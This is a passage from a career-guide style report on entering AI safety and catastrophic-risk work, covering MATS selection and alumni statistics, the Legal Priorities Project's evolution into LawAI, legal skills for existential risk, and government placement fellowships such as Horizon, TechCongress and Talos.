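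Mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who did not, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Applicants with such referees had probably already done relevant work, so the referee's name may not be why they did better. Applicants with referees in government did slightly better than those without (12.2% against 8.3%), although the written summary describes government references as a disadvantage. Only applicants with referees from industry outside AI were ranked less often than those without.

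Applying again is common and seems worthwhile. About a quarter of the applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some of the difference must come from who decides to return, since people MATS rejected early may well give up.

None of this shows whether MATS picks the people who go on to do the best research. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares three earlier cohorts' applications with the marks their mentors later gave them. The applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those marks, although the written summary gives a figure below 25% for every cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. These results understate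 what selection does, because mentors only mark people who were admitted. A trait can predict little about who does best within that group and still help applicants reach the standard for admission. The results still suggest that choosing between two good applicants is partly guesswork and that a rejection isn't an accurate measure of ability.

Applicants spend a good deal of time on this guesswork. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, 13 of them on questions for particular streams. SPAR, another mentored research programme, also rejected yeedrag, but two mentors then wrote to ask whether the applicant had got in. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag joined after talking to the organisers. Pivotal, which accepts around 3% of applicants, has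 cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. MATS has also shortened its form, but it forbids applicants to use language models to write any part of it unless a test explicitly allows them.

### What becomes of the fellows

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships, including the five in the table and Talos, which places people in policy jobs. Of these people, 72 (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards and 80 (12.4%) had done one before. The share going on to another was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA. Thirteen people had moved between ERA and GovAI, in either direction.

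Clay thought it rather inefficient for people to do more than one fellowship, since none of the nine is meant to prepare them for the others. A reader replied that a fellowship is a form of paid career change, which takes some people three months and others six. The reader has a point, particularly if the second programme has a different subject or mentor. The true share of repeaters is probably higher than 11.1%, because some of the profiles belonged to people still in their first fellowship, and people often leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn.

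Clay also estimated that about 80% of the fellows were still working in AI safety. He produced the figure quickly, using AI tools, and told a surprised reader that he had no formal definition of safety work and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He separately estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at the companies building the most advanced models but not explicitly on safety teams. The 80% is a reasonable first guess, but a stricter definition of safety work might give a much lower number from the same profiles.

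MATS has given similar figures for its own alumni. When it opened applications for summer 2026, it said about 80% were working in AI safety and security, and its website now gives 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. Neither page explains who counts as working in the field, and a 2024 survey of alumni from the first four MATS programmes shows why this matters. Of the 72 who responded, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, but this included the 29% who were doing research without an employer. Only 49% had a job or internship in the subject. The respondents were also only 46% of the alumni who could have taken part. The share among all of those alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment or control, to about 90%, if all of them did.

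In the 2024 replies, just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave further details had accepted an offer. Two-thirds had published something on alignment, most often a post on LessWrong. Peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value for 82% of respondents, and 72% said the same of mentorship. A few had regrets. One said they would otherwise have become a better programmer, and another came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and less interested in the subject.

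A larger survey followed in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 replies, of which the unsigned review analyses 106. The review's written conclusions do not match its tables. The text puts the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+" across cohorts, but the table gives 83% to 100%. The table also puts the share at frontier AI companies at 50% to 100%. In the latest cohort, the two shares are 94% and 100%. Some people might reasonably tick both boxes, but almost a whole cohort is unlikely to, so the writer may have miscoded the answers. MATS's employment figures from this survey are best not used until someone corrects them.

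A smaller conflict, between the text and the table, concerns what alumni gained. According to the text, connections and credentials mattered most and skills mattered less. In the table, "increased research/technical skill" comes first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The text is defensible if the last three are added together, but some alumni may have named more than one of them. It seems fairest to conclude that fellows gain both skills and credentials, and that the survey data can't be used to separate the two. The difference might matter to an employer, since a credential helps a fellow get a post without making them better at it.

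### How much difference a fellowship makes

A fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so even an accurate figure for how many alumni stay in the field is not enough to measure it. Suppose that 75 of 100 fellows are working in AI safety two years later. If 65 of them would have got there anyway, the fellowship brought ten people into the field. If only 15 would have, it brought in 60.

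A fair number of fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. People apply because they already want this career, and mentors choose those who look most likely to succeed in it. Mentors' preference for applicants with a referee at a safety organisation suggests that some fellows already had contacts in the field. Comparing fellows with the general population, or with all rejected applicants, would therefore overstate the programme's effect.

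Asking the fellows doesn't solve the problem. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim, and few people can say with confidence what they would have done without the programme. Some individual cases are more persuasive. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research and knows first-hand how it began, says it almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. However, MATS uses his remark in its advertising, and nobody collects similar remarks from people who would have founded something sooner if they had skipped the programme.

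A fellowship's effect on the field may also differ from its effect on the fellows. If employers have a fixed number of posts, a fellowship could change who gets them without adding to the number of researchers. But founders create posts for other people, and MATS estimates that around 10% of its alumni have helped start an organisation or research team. Funders need to know about both effects. One grantmaker told Clay that fellowship programmes had been "a bit puzzling" to evaluate, and Clay reports that several people who run them want an estimate of the programmes' counterfactual effect.

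Runner-up applicants could serve as a comparison group. In summer 2026 mentors put 189 people on their lists, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. Both groups had passed the same tests. MATS could follow them for two years and compare how many in each group were working in the field. Clay's method of checking public profiles would work better than a survey, because people on the waiting list have little reason to answer MATS's emails but many have public profiles. Whoever reads the profiles should judge each person's current job without knowing which group they belonged to.

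The two groups would not be identical, since mentors ranked the people on the waiting list lower. The best comparison is between the last people to receive offers and the first to miss out, ideally within the same stream, where the difference in ranking may owe more to luck than to ability. This is more plausible because applications predict so little about later performance. MATS could also draw lots between applicants whom a mentor can't separate. Some people on the waiting list will have received late offers or joined another fellowship. Leaving them out would bias the result, so the study would have to group people by whether they originally received an offer. It would therefore measure MATS against the next-best option, which may be a place at ERA or Pivotal. That would help applicants choose between programmes, but it would not show funders whether to support fellowships at all.

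The other difficulty is the small sample. If 75% of the 126 and 60% of the 63 were in the field after two years, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. With one cohort, researchers could therefore detect only a large effect, and comparing only people near the cut-off would widen the margin further. MATS now runs three programmes a year, and combining three cohorts of this size would reduce the margin to about eight points. That would be enough to distinguish a fellowship that changes many careers from one that mostly selects people who would have entered the field anyway.

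## From law: legal practice and scholarship applied to catastrophic risk

Law students who joined the effective altruism movement used to hear that they should "earn to give" rather than look for useful legal work. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, connects this advice with a belief among the movement's own lawyers that law could do little for its causes. One told him that "litigation is useless, law is useless". Bliss found that within a few years, people in the movement had come to see much more value in legal and political work, and a small group of lawyers had set out to find which legal work was worth doing.

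### The Legal Priorities Project and its turn to AI

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came from an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in about 2018, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Institute for Law and AI*. The organisation's own history, in LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, begins in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard and started the project with help from two others. It launched publicly in August 2020 and published a research agenda in January 2021. There, Winter and his co-authors observed that legal scholars had paid little attention to existential risk, and proposed a method for deciding which legal problems to work on first.

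Engineered pandemics were an early focus. The staff thought that one could kill huge numbers of people, that governments were neglecting the danger, and that lawsuits might help, for example against laboratories with unsafe practices. They considered AI highly important and just as neglected, but saw less for a lawyer to do about it. They also hired a small litigation team, which later moved towards advising on legislation and regulation.

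By early 2023 the staff of the Legal Priorities Project had changed their minds about AI. In its annual report for 2022, the project explained that very capable AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner, and that ChatGPT and its successors had made officials and law professors take the subject seriously. Researchers had also begun to agree on useful measures, such as safety tests and controls on computing power, and these needed legal detail. The project's older work looked less promising. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to the field, had collapsed, and policymakers had become warier of anything labelled longtermist. The project also thought it had largely made the general case for protecting future generations, so further papers on it would add less. The staff decided to concentrate on US law, because an American company seemed most likely to build the most dangerous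 systems, and to write more reports for officials, which they could finish faster than journal articles.

The project has since become the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, with hubs in Washington and Cambridge, England. It has one team for US law and policy, one for EU law, and a third, called Legal Frontiers, for more speculative ideas such as designing AI systems that obey the law. LawAI now says its mission is to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law", and its description of itself doesn't mention existential risk. Given what the project wrote about longtermism in 2023, at least some of this change in wording is probably deliberate. A specialist in administrative law can now apply without holding any particular view about human extinction. But a lawyer who wants to work on pandemics or nuclear war, and not on how AI might affect them, will have to find another organization.

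### Bliss's study of the lawyers

Bliss spent three years on his study. For five months in 2021 and 2022 he observed the Legal Priorities Project from inside, sitting in on 59 online meetings and reading internal documents. He also interviewed 53 people who worked full time for eighteen organisations, and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops.

During the study, Bliss went from observer to participant. He kept attending the project's meetings after the five months were over and contributed to its discussions of strategy. He acknowledges this, and says that his good relations with the group probably colour some of his interpretations. According to the project's annual report, he also took up a one-year residency there as a senior research fellow. The report lists his article among the project's own papers. Bliss thinks that the group's habit of inviting criticism reduces the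 danger of bias, but that habit is one of his findings, so it can hardly serve as independent evidence for the others. His detailed descriptions of how these lawyers make decisions seem fairly reliable, but his praise for the culture calls for more caution.

Bliss calls the way these lawyers work the "priorities methodology". Most public-interest lawyers start with a cause, either because a community asks for help or because they already share its politics, but the lawyers Bliss studied try to start without one. They compare problems by how many people each one affects and how badly, how much attention it already gets, and how far extra effort would help, and then choose the one where they seem able to do the most good. This explains how they could switch from pandemics to AI so readily. AI had always scored well on the first two criteria, and it scored well on the third once governments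 wanted advice about it.

After choosing a cause, they work backwards from the goal to a tactic. Bliss saw an internal chart that began with a world in which humanity's long-term potential is safe. One step towards this was for policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. For that, the project needed affiliates in policy careers and relationships with policymakers. To get those, it first had to build ties with organisations already doing policy outreach, a task that a member of staff could start on. At each step they also ask what would happen if they did nothing. Before deciding whether to comment on a United Nations declaration on future generations, they discussed at length whether their comments would change anything and what else they could do with the time.

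This may protect lawyers from suing merely because that is what they know how to do, but it takes a lot of time. In its annual report, the project lists as a mistake a strategy discussion that lasted several months and sometimes made it hard for staff to connect their own goals to the organisation's. One of Bliss's interviewees, making a similar complaint, said that people eventually have to stick to a path for a while. Bliss cites an earlier study that found that only 14% of public-interest law organisations in the United States went through extensive formal decision-making, and the time required may be one reason.

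Bliss also describes four norms that support the method. The first is uncertainty. Members say how confident they are in a claim and distrust people who sound too sure. The second, which he calls deliberative rationality, favours slow reasoning over strong feeling. Some interviewees regretted this a little. One had worked in animal welfare, where colleagues often cried together in meetings, and found it much harder to feel anything for people who don't exist yet.

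The third norm is "supportive dissent". Weekly meetings opened with a round of achievements and thanks, and participants often asked for counterarguments to positions they had just defended. Bliss thought they questioned one another's assumptions far more than academics do. The fourth, "epistemic identity", is a reluctance to identify with the group. Even full-time staff hesitated to call themselves effective altruists or longtermists because they feared a label would make it harder to change their minds. They felt that a shared way of reasoning united them.

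This account is more flattering than that of Ahmed and colleagues, who described a community that passes on moral convictions and factual claims together. Both could be accurate, since people may argue freely in a meeting even after recruitment has narrowed the range of opinion. Bliss himself cites critics who say the existential-risk community is unwelcoming to some objections, including doubts about whether AI deserves so much attention.

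A lawyer who has worked on civil-rights or environmental campaigns might find the culture odd for another reason. Large movements usually depend on a shared identity, strong emotion and confident demands, and Bliss notes that lawyers working on catastrophic risk cultivate almost the opposite. Many of them preferred to stay a small group of experts because they worried that a mass movement would politicise the subject.

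### Legal skills that transfer

Administrative lawyers read statutes closely to find out what an agency may or must do. This skill matters here because an agency that already has the necessary power can act without waiting for a new law. American agencies weigh costs against benefits before they issue major regulations, but a small chance of an enormous disaster is hard to fit into that analysis. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project ran a writing competition on how to improve it, with prizes from $2,500 to $30,000 and a judging panel that included a retired economist from the White House office that reviews regulations. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former summer fellow of the project, won with a paper on catastrophic risk and agency analysis. LawAI's turn to US law calls for the same skill. The project singled out several topics, including the "major questions doctrine", under which American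 courts expect an agency to show clear authority from Congress before it decides something of great importance. A regulator who overlooks the doctrine could lose even a sensible AI safety rule in court.

International lawyers can help design treaties and institutions. In 2023 the Legal Priorities Project published a review of models and proposals for international AI institutions, which gives people designing such institutions a range of precedents to start from. José Villalobos, Matthijs Maas and Winter were also working on a paper arguing that several existing frameworks in international law, read together, already create a duty for states to reduce existential risk. A government might reply that it never agreed to such a general duty, so much of the work is showing how much the existing rules already require.

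The project also did research for the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which gather existing obligations of this kind into one document. They include duties on early warning systems and on nuclear and biological weapons. Governments may not obey such documents, however. One of Bliss's interviewees called the international health regulations the most advanced in the international system, but pointed out that countries had not respected them during Covid.

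Liability is harder to apply because nobody could sue after human extinction, so a lawyer has to find an earlier point at which a court might step in. Bliss's examples are enforcing regulations against a laboratory that develops a dangerous technology unsafely, and suing an AI company to stop it releasing a risky product. The lawyers he studied had advised others on whether imposing an existential risk could itself create liability under tort law (the law of civil wrongs), human rights law or criminal law. But a lawsuit usually needs a living claimant, whose wish for quick compensation may conflict with the lawyer's aim of winning a ruling that will protect people centuries from now.

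Courts have differed on claims made on behalf of future generations. According to research Bliss cites, 81 national constitutions refer to future generations, and in 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on a duty to them when it ruled against the national climate law. In 2020, an American appeals court dismissed a climate case brought by 21 young people because it found that they lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. The lawyers in Bliss's study knew that a legal right may change very little in practice.

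Practising lawyers can probably be useful soonest in drafting. LawAI says it turns "vague wish lists into concrete text", and that a single word can change how a law works. The narrow definition of existential risk that the US Congress adopted in 2022 is a good example. Martínez and Winter studied how ordinary people understand the term "existential risk", partly to help lawmakers who want to use it. LawAI's EU team works on the code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The organisation claims to have significantly shaped how the EU implements its rules, but it doesn't name the passages its advice changed.

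These skills are fairly well paid. In a recent advertisement, LawAI offered research scholars $100,000 to $140,000 a year and senior research scholars $125,000 to $175,000. It was willing to pay more for exceptional experience, such as more than a decade in federal agencies, advising Congress on technology, or drafting model legislation, none of which requires a background in existential risk.

### What lawyers have to relearn

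Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that lawyers were badly prepared to deal with catastrophic risk. In Bliss's summary, a lawyer assumes whatever helps the client and tries to persuade others of it, whereas a scientist tries to find out whether it is true. Posner wanted law schools to recruit more students with scientific training and to teach some basic science themselves. The lawyers Bliss met mostly had no scientific training and had picked up their habits of reasoning from effective altruism.

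The biggest adjustment for lawyers is reasoning with numerical probabilities. Legal standards such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "probable cause" don't come with numbers, and some of Bliss's interviewees worried that judges would struggle with risks expressed as numbers. Suppose a laboratory's work carries a 1% chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 100 million people. A lawyer used to civil trials, where a claimant has to show that something is more likely than not, may feel that 1% is no case at all. A risk researcher would calculate an expected loss of a million lives (0.01 × 100 million) and conclude that it justifies very expensive precautions.

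The two ways of thinking are compatible, but the lawyer has to treat the 1% as the fact to prove. American negligence law also has a precedent for this. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Existential risk is unfamiliar because lawyers have to apply this comparison to events that have never happened and whose probability is disputed. One interviewee said that reducing the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 10% would be a major win, but nobody could directly observe the reduction.

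Lawyers also need enough technical knowledge to tell where a rule should apply. A law about how businesses use an AI system may do nothing about a danger that arises during training, and a lawyer who doesn't know how training works could miss the gap. To find out which legal measures would do most against biological risks, Laurens Prins of the Legal Priorities Project interviewed specialists and drew up a list of risk factors and ten intermediate goals. He then surveyed experts in science, public health, law and other areas, asking them to rank these by priority. Other lawyers could use this approach, which let him find out what mattered without becoming a biologist.

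The project also planned experiments. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski designed studies in which real judges would decide the same cases about catastrophic risk under different laws, to see which laws led to more protective decisions. Posner says the idea of testing a legal proposition by experiment "horrifies the lawyer", so this approach is very different from normal legal scholarship.

The last adjustment is to tone, because advocates learn to sound certain and colleagues in this field may trust them less for it. For one of its research posts, LawAI now asks for people who state how certain they are and are comfortable making no recommendation when the evidence is too weak. But lawyers still need some advocacy when they advise officials. Bliss's interviewees said that officials dislike hearing every doubt, and one explained that "you need to speak a different dialect with them".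 A lawyer therefore has to be frank about uncertainty while deciding what to recommend, and then present the recommendation fairly firmly. It isn't obvious how much doubt an honest adviser can leave out, and Bliss doesn't settle the question.

### Seasonal fellowships and the summer institute

People usually enter through one of LawAI's fellowships, which run in summer and winter. These work much like the research fellowships already described, but a fellow's project may be a law review article, a policy brief or research for LawAI's advisory work. The table gives the terms for summer 2027, from LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*.

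| Track | Weekly pay | Where | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Law and Policy | $2,000, plus $10,000 for people who move to Washington | Washington, with some exceptions | People who have studied or worked in US law |
| EU Law | £1,000, plus £7,000 for people who move to Cambridge | Cambridge, England, with some exceptions | People who have studied or worked in EU law |
| Legal Frontiers | $1,800 in the US; £1,000 in the UK or EU | Mostly remote | Mainly lawyers, but also people from fields such as economics, history or computer science |

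The US track runs for ten weeks, from 14 June to 20 August, and pays fellows who move to Washington for it a total of $30,000 before tax. The EU track's terms have changed since summer 2026, when LawAI paid fellows €2,000 a week for ten weeks. If the 2027 fellowship is equally long, fellows who move to Cambridge will receive roughly the same total as before, but those who already live there will receive much less.

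The application takes little time compared with those for the technical fellowships. On the US track, LawAI asks for a 20-minute form, a recorded interview of about the same length on how the applicant thinks AI will affect society, and a 45-minute conversation with a member of its research staff. Applicants need no previous work on AI, and incoming first-year law students are eligible. The Legal Frontiers track has a similar process, but LawAI expects applicants without a legal background to explain how their research could improve law or policy, and anyone who wants to do technical research has to find their own technical supervisor.

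Former fellows have gone on to the US Department of Commerce, the EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute, AI companies, universities and LawAI itself. LawAI lists these destinations in its advertisements without saying how many fellows went to each, so the list shows where fellows can go but not how likely each destination is.

LawAI runs a shorter event for people who can't spare a summer. Its *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026* brought about 90 people to Warrenton, Virginia, from the evening of 15 July to the morning of 18 July, with travel, lodging and meals paid. The programme included talks on liability, insurance and the regulation of computing power, and participants could present their own work. Only US lawyers, law students and legal academics could apply. The first institute, a week in Oxford in 2022, was smaller but much more international, with 35 participants from eighteen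 countries.

The Legal Priorities Project wanted that first institute to reach people who knew little about its ideas, and the institute's records show that 402 of the 473 applicants had little or no previous exposure to longtermism. Only 14 of those 402 took part (3.5%), compared with 21 of the other 71 (30%), a rate about eight times as high. Applicants who already knew the ideas may have written better applications or had more relevant plans, so the gap doesn't prove that the organisers preferred people who agreed with them.

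Participants reported that the week in Oxford affected what they did next. One turned down an offer from a corporate law firm to look for policy work, and another started a working group on law and AI. However, the organisers chose which replies to publish, four months after the event, and the student who turned down the law firm may already have had doubts before attending.

### Three careers and one search for senior staff

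José Villalobos entered the field through a fellowship. The Legal Priorities Project's *Highlights from LPP's field-building efforts* lists him among the fifteen summer fellows of 2021, chosen from 148 applicants. He spent that summer on a report about whether lawsuits could reduce existential risk. The project hired him in 2022 to work on international law and policy, and he finished the report there. The project then used the report in its search for legal strategies against biological risks.

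Mackenzie Arnold, a Harvard Law graduate, joined the project in 2022 as head of strategy and community building, a job that involved little legal research. Arnold then took leave to assist a judge as a clerk, a common credential for ambitious American lawyers. LawAI, where Arnold is now director of US policy, mentions a clerkship at the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in its description of Arnold. The break from existential-risk work evidently did not hurt Arnold's career, and the credential may help in a job that requires persuading officials.

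Cullen O'Keefe, also from Harvard Law, helped start the project and then worked at OpenAI, where he led a policy team. He stayed on the project's board while he was there, which meant that an AI company employee helped oversee an organisation that advises on regulating such companies. He later returned as LawAI's director of research. He could move between a company and a nonprofit because both needed someone who understood law and AI.

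All three knew the organisation when it was still small. In early 2022 the project advertised one visiting and three permanent posts for senior researchers and received 79 applications, including 38 from full, associate or assistant professors. It made one offer, to Maas, who had been one of its summer fellows the year before. The project said that most applicants, although highly qualified, were too new to its priorities. This suggests that an experienced lawyer may benefit from a summer fellowship, even if it looks like a step down, or at least from writing on the subject. This may matter less now that LawAI so highly values experience in agencies and Congress.

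### The law-teaching route

A lawyer can also study catastrophic risk as a professor. In the United States, people who want a permanent teaching post usually first spend a year or two as a visiting assistant professor or fellow at a law school. They use the time to write articles, which hiring committees read closely, and then apply for tenure-track jobs across the country.

LawAI's *Academic Fellowship* is a new alternative to those posts, and applications for the first round closed on 31 July 2026. It pays $130,000 a year for two years, with a possible third. Fellows have an academic mentor and spend most of their time writing for law journals. They can hire research assistants and have at least $5,000 a year for travel to conferences and job talks. Before they apply for jobs, LawAI gives them practice interviews and detailed comments on their applications. Fellows don't have to teach,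 which leaves more time for writing. But a hiring committee may want evidence that a candidate can teach, so LawAI offers to help fellows find a course to teach.

A committee may also wonder whether someone paid by an advocacy-minded think tank is free to disagree with it. LawAI promises that fellows will choose their own questions and conclusions, publish without its approval, and never have to work for its consulting clients. Its donors have no say over fellows' research or selection, except that some employees who help choose fellows have also donated. These are strong guarantees, but they mostly apply after hiring. LawAI selects fellows partly for their research interests, and asks whether those interests fit a future in which AI brings changes at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. Scholars who expect AI to matter much less than that seem less likely to be selected, though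 they would be free to say so as fellows.

The University of Alabama School of Law's *Law Visiting Professorship* is more traditional than LawAI's fellowship. In April 2026 the school advertised for its first AI Risk Governance Fellow, on a one-year contract renewable for a second. The fellow teaches, organises scholarly events on law and AI safety, helps with media work and does research on subjects ranging from constitutional law to tax. The fellow has less time to write than at LawAI, but gains teaching experience and law faculty colleagues who can vouch for them on the job market.

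Whether law schools will want these candidates depends partly on what law professors think of the subject. Martínez and Winter surveyed professors internationally for *Protecting Future Generations*. Bliss reports that respondents generally believed legal action taken today can affect existential risk and the long-term future. This makes a hiring committee less likely to dismiss the topic as science fiction. But professors who care about future generations may have been more willing to respond, and those who think law can affect the distant future may still not want to give a scarce permanent post to someone who studies it. The project later classed surveys of law professors as research done mainly to build the field, and decided to do less such research.

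Colin Bradley, one of the project's 2021 fellows, shows another way to handle the problem. Two of his fellowship projects later appeared in the *Yale Law Journal* and the *Stanford Law Review*, which are among the most prestigious American law journals. Their titles concern political legitimacy and how to count the population when drawing electoral districts, and neither mentions catastrophe. A young scholar can apparently use time paid for by this field to build a mainstream reputation first. LawAI's new fellows are supposed to write about AI from the start, and the first of them will probably not face hiring committees until autumn 2027.

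## From government and policy work, and from research into government

LawAI's staff mostly advise governments from outside. Other people who worry about catastrophic risks take jobs inside government, and some officials leave to do research. Most of the organised routes are in AI policy, partly because the US Congress has few technical advisers. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until 1995, when Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed it. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues for rebuilding the office. Nonprofits now pay scientists and engineers to work for legislators, which has led to a long argument about whose interests these people serve.

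### What officials know and what they lack

People who have worked in a legislature know who handles a subject and who can act on it. In the House of Representatives, committee staff usually write the technical briefings, which each member's own staff then adapt to the member's priorities, according to an article for Transformer by Irwin (2026) about a new AI post in Congress. So a researcher with a finding about AI may do better to approach the committee staff. But the House's select committee on China, which has a team of technology specialists, can't amend a bill or send one to the full House. A former aide would already know this, while an outsider could spend weeks briefing that team before finding out. Former officials can also often tell which proposals an agency would refuse to carry out, and which could pass this year.

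People from government usually have less to show a research employer. Much of what officials write is internal, unsigned or secret, so someone may have shaped an important rule without publishing anything. Few have trained an AI model or run a laboratory experiment. Knowledge of government doesn't fully make up for this, at least at MATS, where mentors chose no policy applicants with a low research rating.

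It may be easier to teach policy people about AI than to teach AI experts about policy. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and met many people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. The basics may be enough to explain a safety test to a minister, but designing a test probably takes more technical knowledge.

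Serving officials can learn some of this without leaving their jobs. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* takes staff from Congress and the executive branch, including military personnel. To put the course on a résumé, they have to attend nine of its twelve sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an interview exam. GovAI tries to keep its dinners to $20 a person and asks participants to check with their ethics office before accepting one.

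People who want to leave government can use a research fellowship to produce something they can publish. GovAI opens its Washington summer fellowship to experienced professionals from neighbouring fields. The people listed in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* include an Air Force veteran with a law degree and a senior fellow who works on national security.

### Two careers between think tanks and the White House

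Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan have both worked in research and in government. Matheny was the founding director of CSET, held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022, and now runs RAND. While in the White House, he hired Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives an account of this based on government records. Buchanan later helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China. He was on leave from his Georgetown professorship, so he didn't have to give up an academic career to enter government.

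Matheny's time in government may have helped RAND aim its research at decisions officials were about to make. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A researcher without government contacts might not have heard about the action until the president signed it.

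This closeness to government also attracted suspicion. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wrote to Matheny asking him to explain RAND's part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI and to identify every RAND employee who had worked with or for the federal government (Benton Institute, *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, 2024). The Trump administration later rescinded a rule restricting chip exports, undoing some of the policy work. Both men already had senior posts at a think tank when they joined the White House, so their careers are not a good guide for a mid-ranking official.

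### How a placement fellowship works

A placement fellowship pays or arranges for someone to work inside a government body or policy organisation. Zwetsloot had moved from a doctorate in political science to a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and then to CSET. He started the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) because he had so few programmes to suggest to the technical people he couldn't hire. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the fellowship's 2027 cohort.

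Horizon recruits people who know about AI, biotechnology or another new technology, and doesn't require policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, historians and doctors. It meets some candidates at short workshops in Washington. In 2026 it held one with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, where participants could meet hiring managers and other people changing careers. The workshop's initial application took about 15 minutes, according to a notice from Harvard University (2026). Fellowship applicants answer written questions and complete interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Fellowship applications closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

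Training runs from January to March, part time and online so that fellows can keep their jobs. It covers how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and ends with a weekend in Washington.

In April and May, fellows look for a host office or think tank. They choose which ones to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon says nearly all fellows find a host and most receive more than one offer.

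Horizon fellows usually start work in the summer. The host organisation supervises them, but Horizon pays their salaries. The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new level for people with about twelve or more years' experience. Everyone also receives $17,000 towards benefits. Junior fellows stay for six months and can only go to think tanks. The others stay for a year, with a possible second term, and can also work in Congress or a federal agency.

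In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he didn't want to pay enough to attract people who would later refuse a government salary. The senior rate may make it harder to avoid attracting them. Horizon also has a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who need less training. It places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible and encourages former government staff to apply, according to Opportunity Desk.

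### TechCongress and Talos

TechCongress, which places people only in Congress, began with a similar frustration. Its founder, Travis Moore, had to work out Representative Henry Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill while serving as his legislative director. Nobody in Congress could answer Moore's technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, and having to do that made him "deeply uncomfortable". He tells the story in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023).

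At first TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering degrees or experience. It has since accepted journalists, economists and public-health researchers, according to Khan in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Applicants write a policy memo and go through several rounds of interviews, and TechCongress sends them a guide to each round. Fellows report to a senior staff member in the office they join, according to a TechCongress advertisement (2026).

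TechCongress fellows work mostly on issues that have little to do with existential risk. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes five fellows whom congressional offices hired that year. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres, but another handles labour, trade, consumer protection, telecommunications and new technology for Representative Jan Schakowsky. Moore told Bordelon that it is "a red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk from AI is therefore probably better suited to Horizon.

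Congressional offices can also take people on very quickly. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for about 50 years, created a special group of AI fellows in 2023. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, had her interview on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August. She spent the following year advising Senator Mark Kelly on AI. Her colleagues in the group included a researcher from GovAI and a former State Department employee who had also worked at Microsoft and Meta (Wagstaff, 2026).

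Talos does similar work in Europe. Its fellows take an eight-week course on AI policy and then spend a week in Brussels meeting officials and researchers. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams says he was one of 20 people chosen from thousands of applicants and took part alongside his doctorate. Talos then matches its top fellows with hosts for paid placements of up to six months, which cost about €20,000 each. Most of the hosts it names are think tanks and campaign groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for European Policy Studies. In a funding appeal, Talos Network said that government bodies may be unable or unwilling to accept staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor. Most of its budget had come from Coefficient Giving, and it wanted €200,000 from other sources to pay for government placements.

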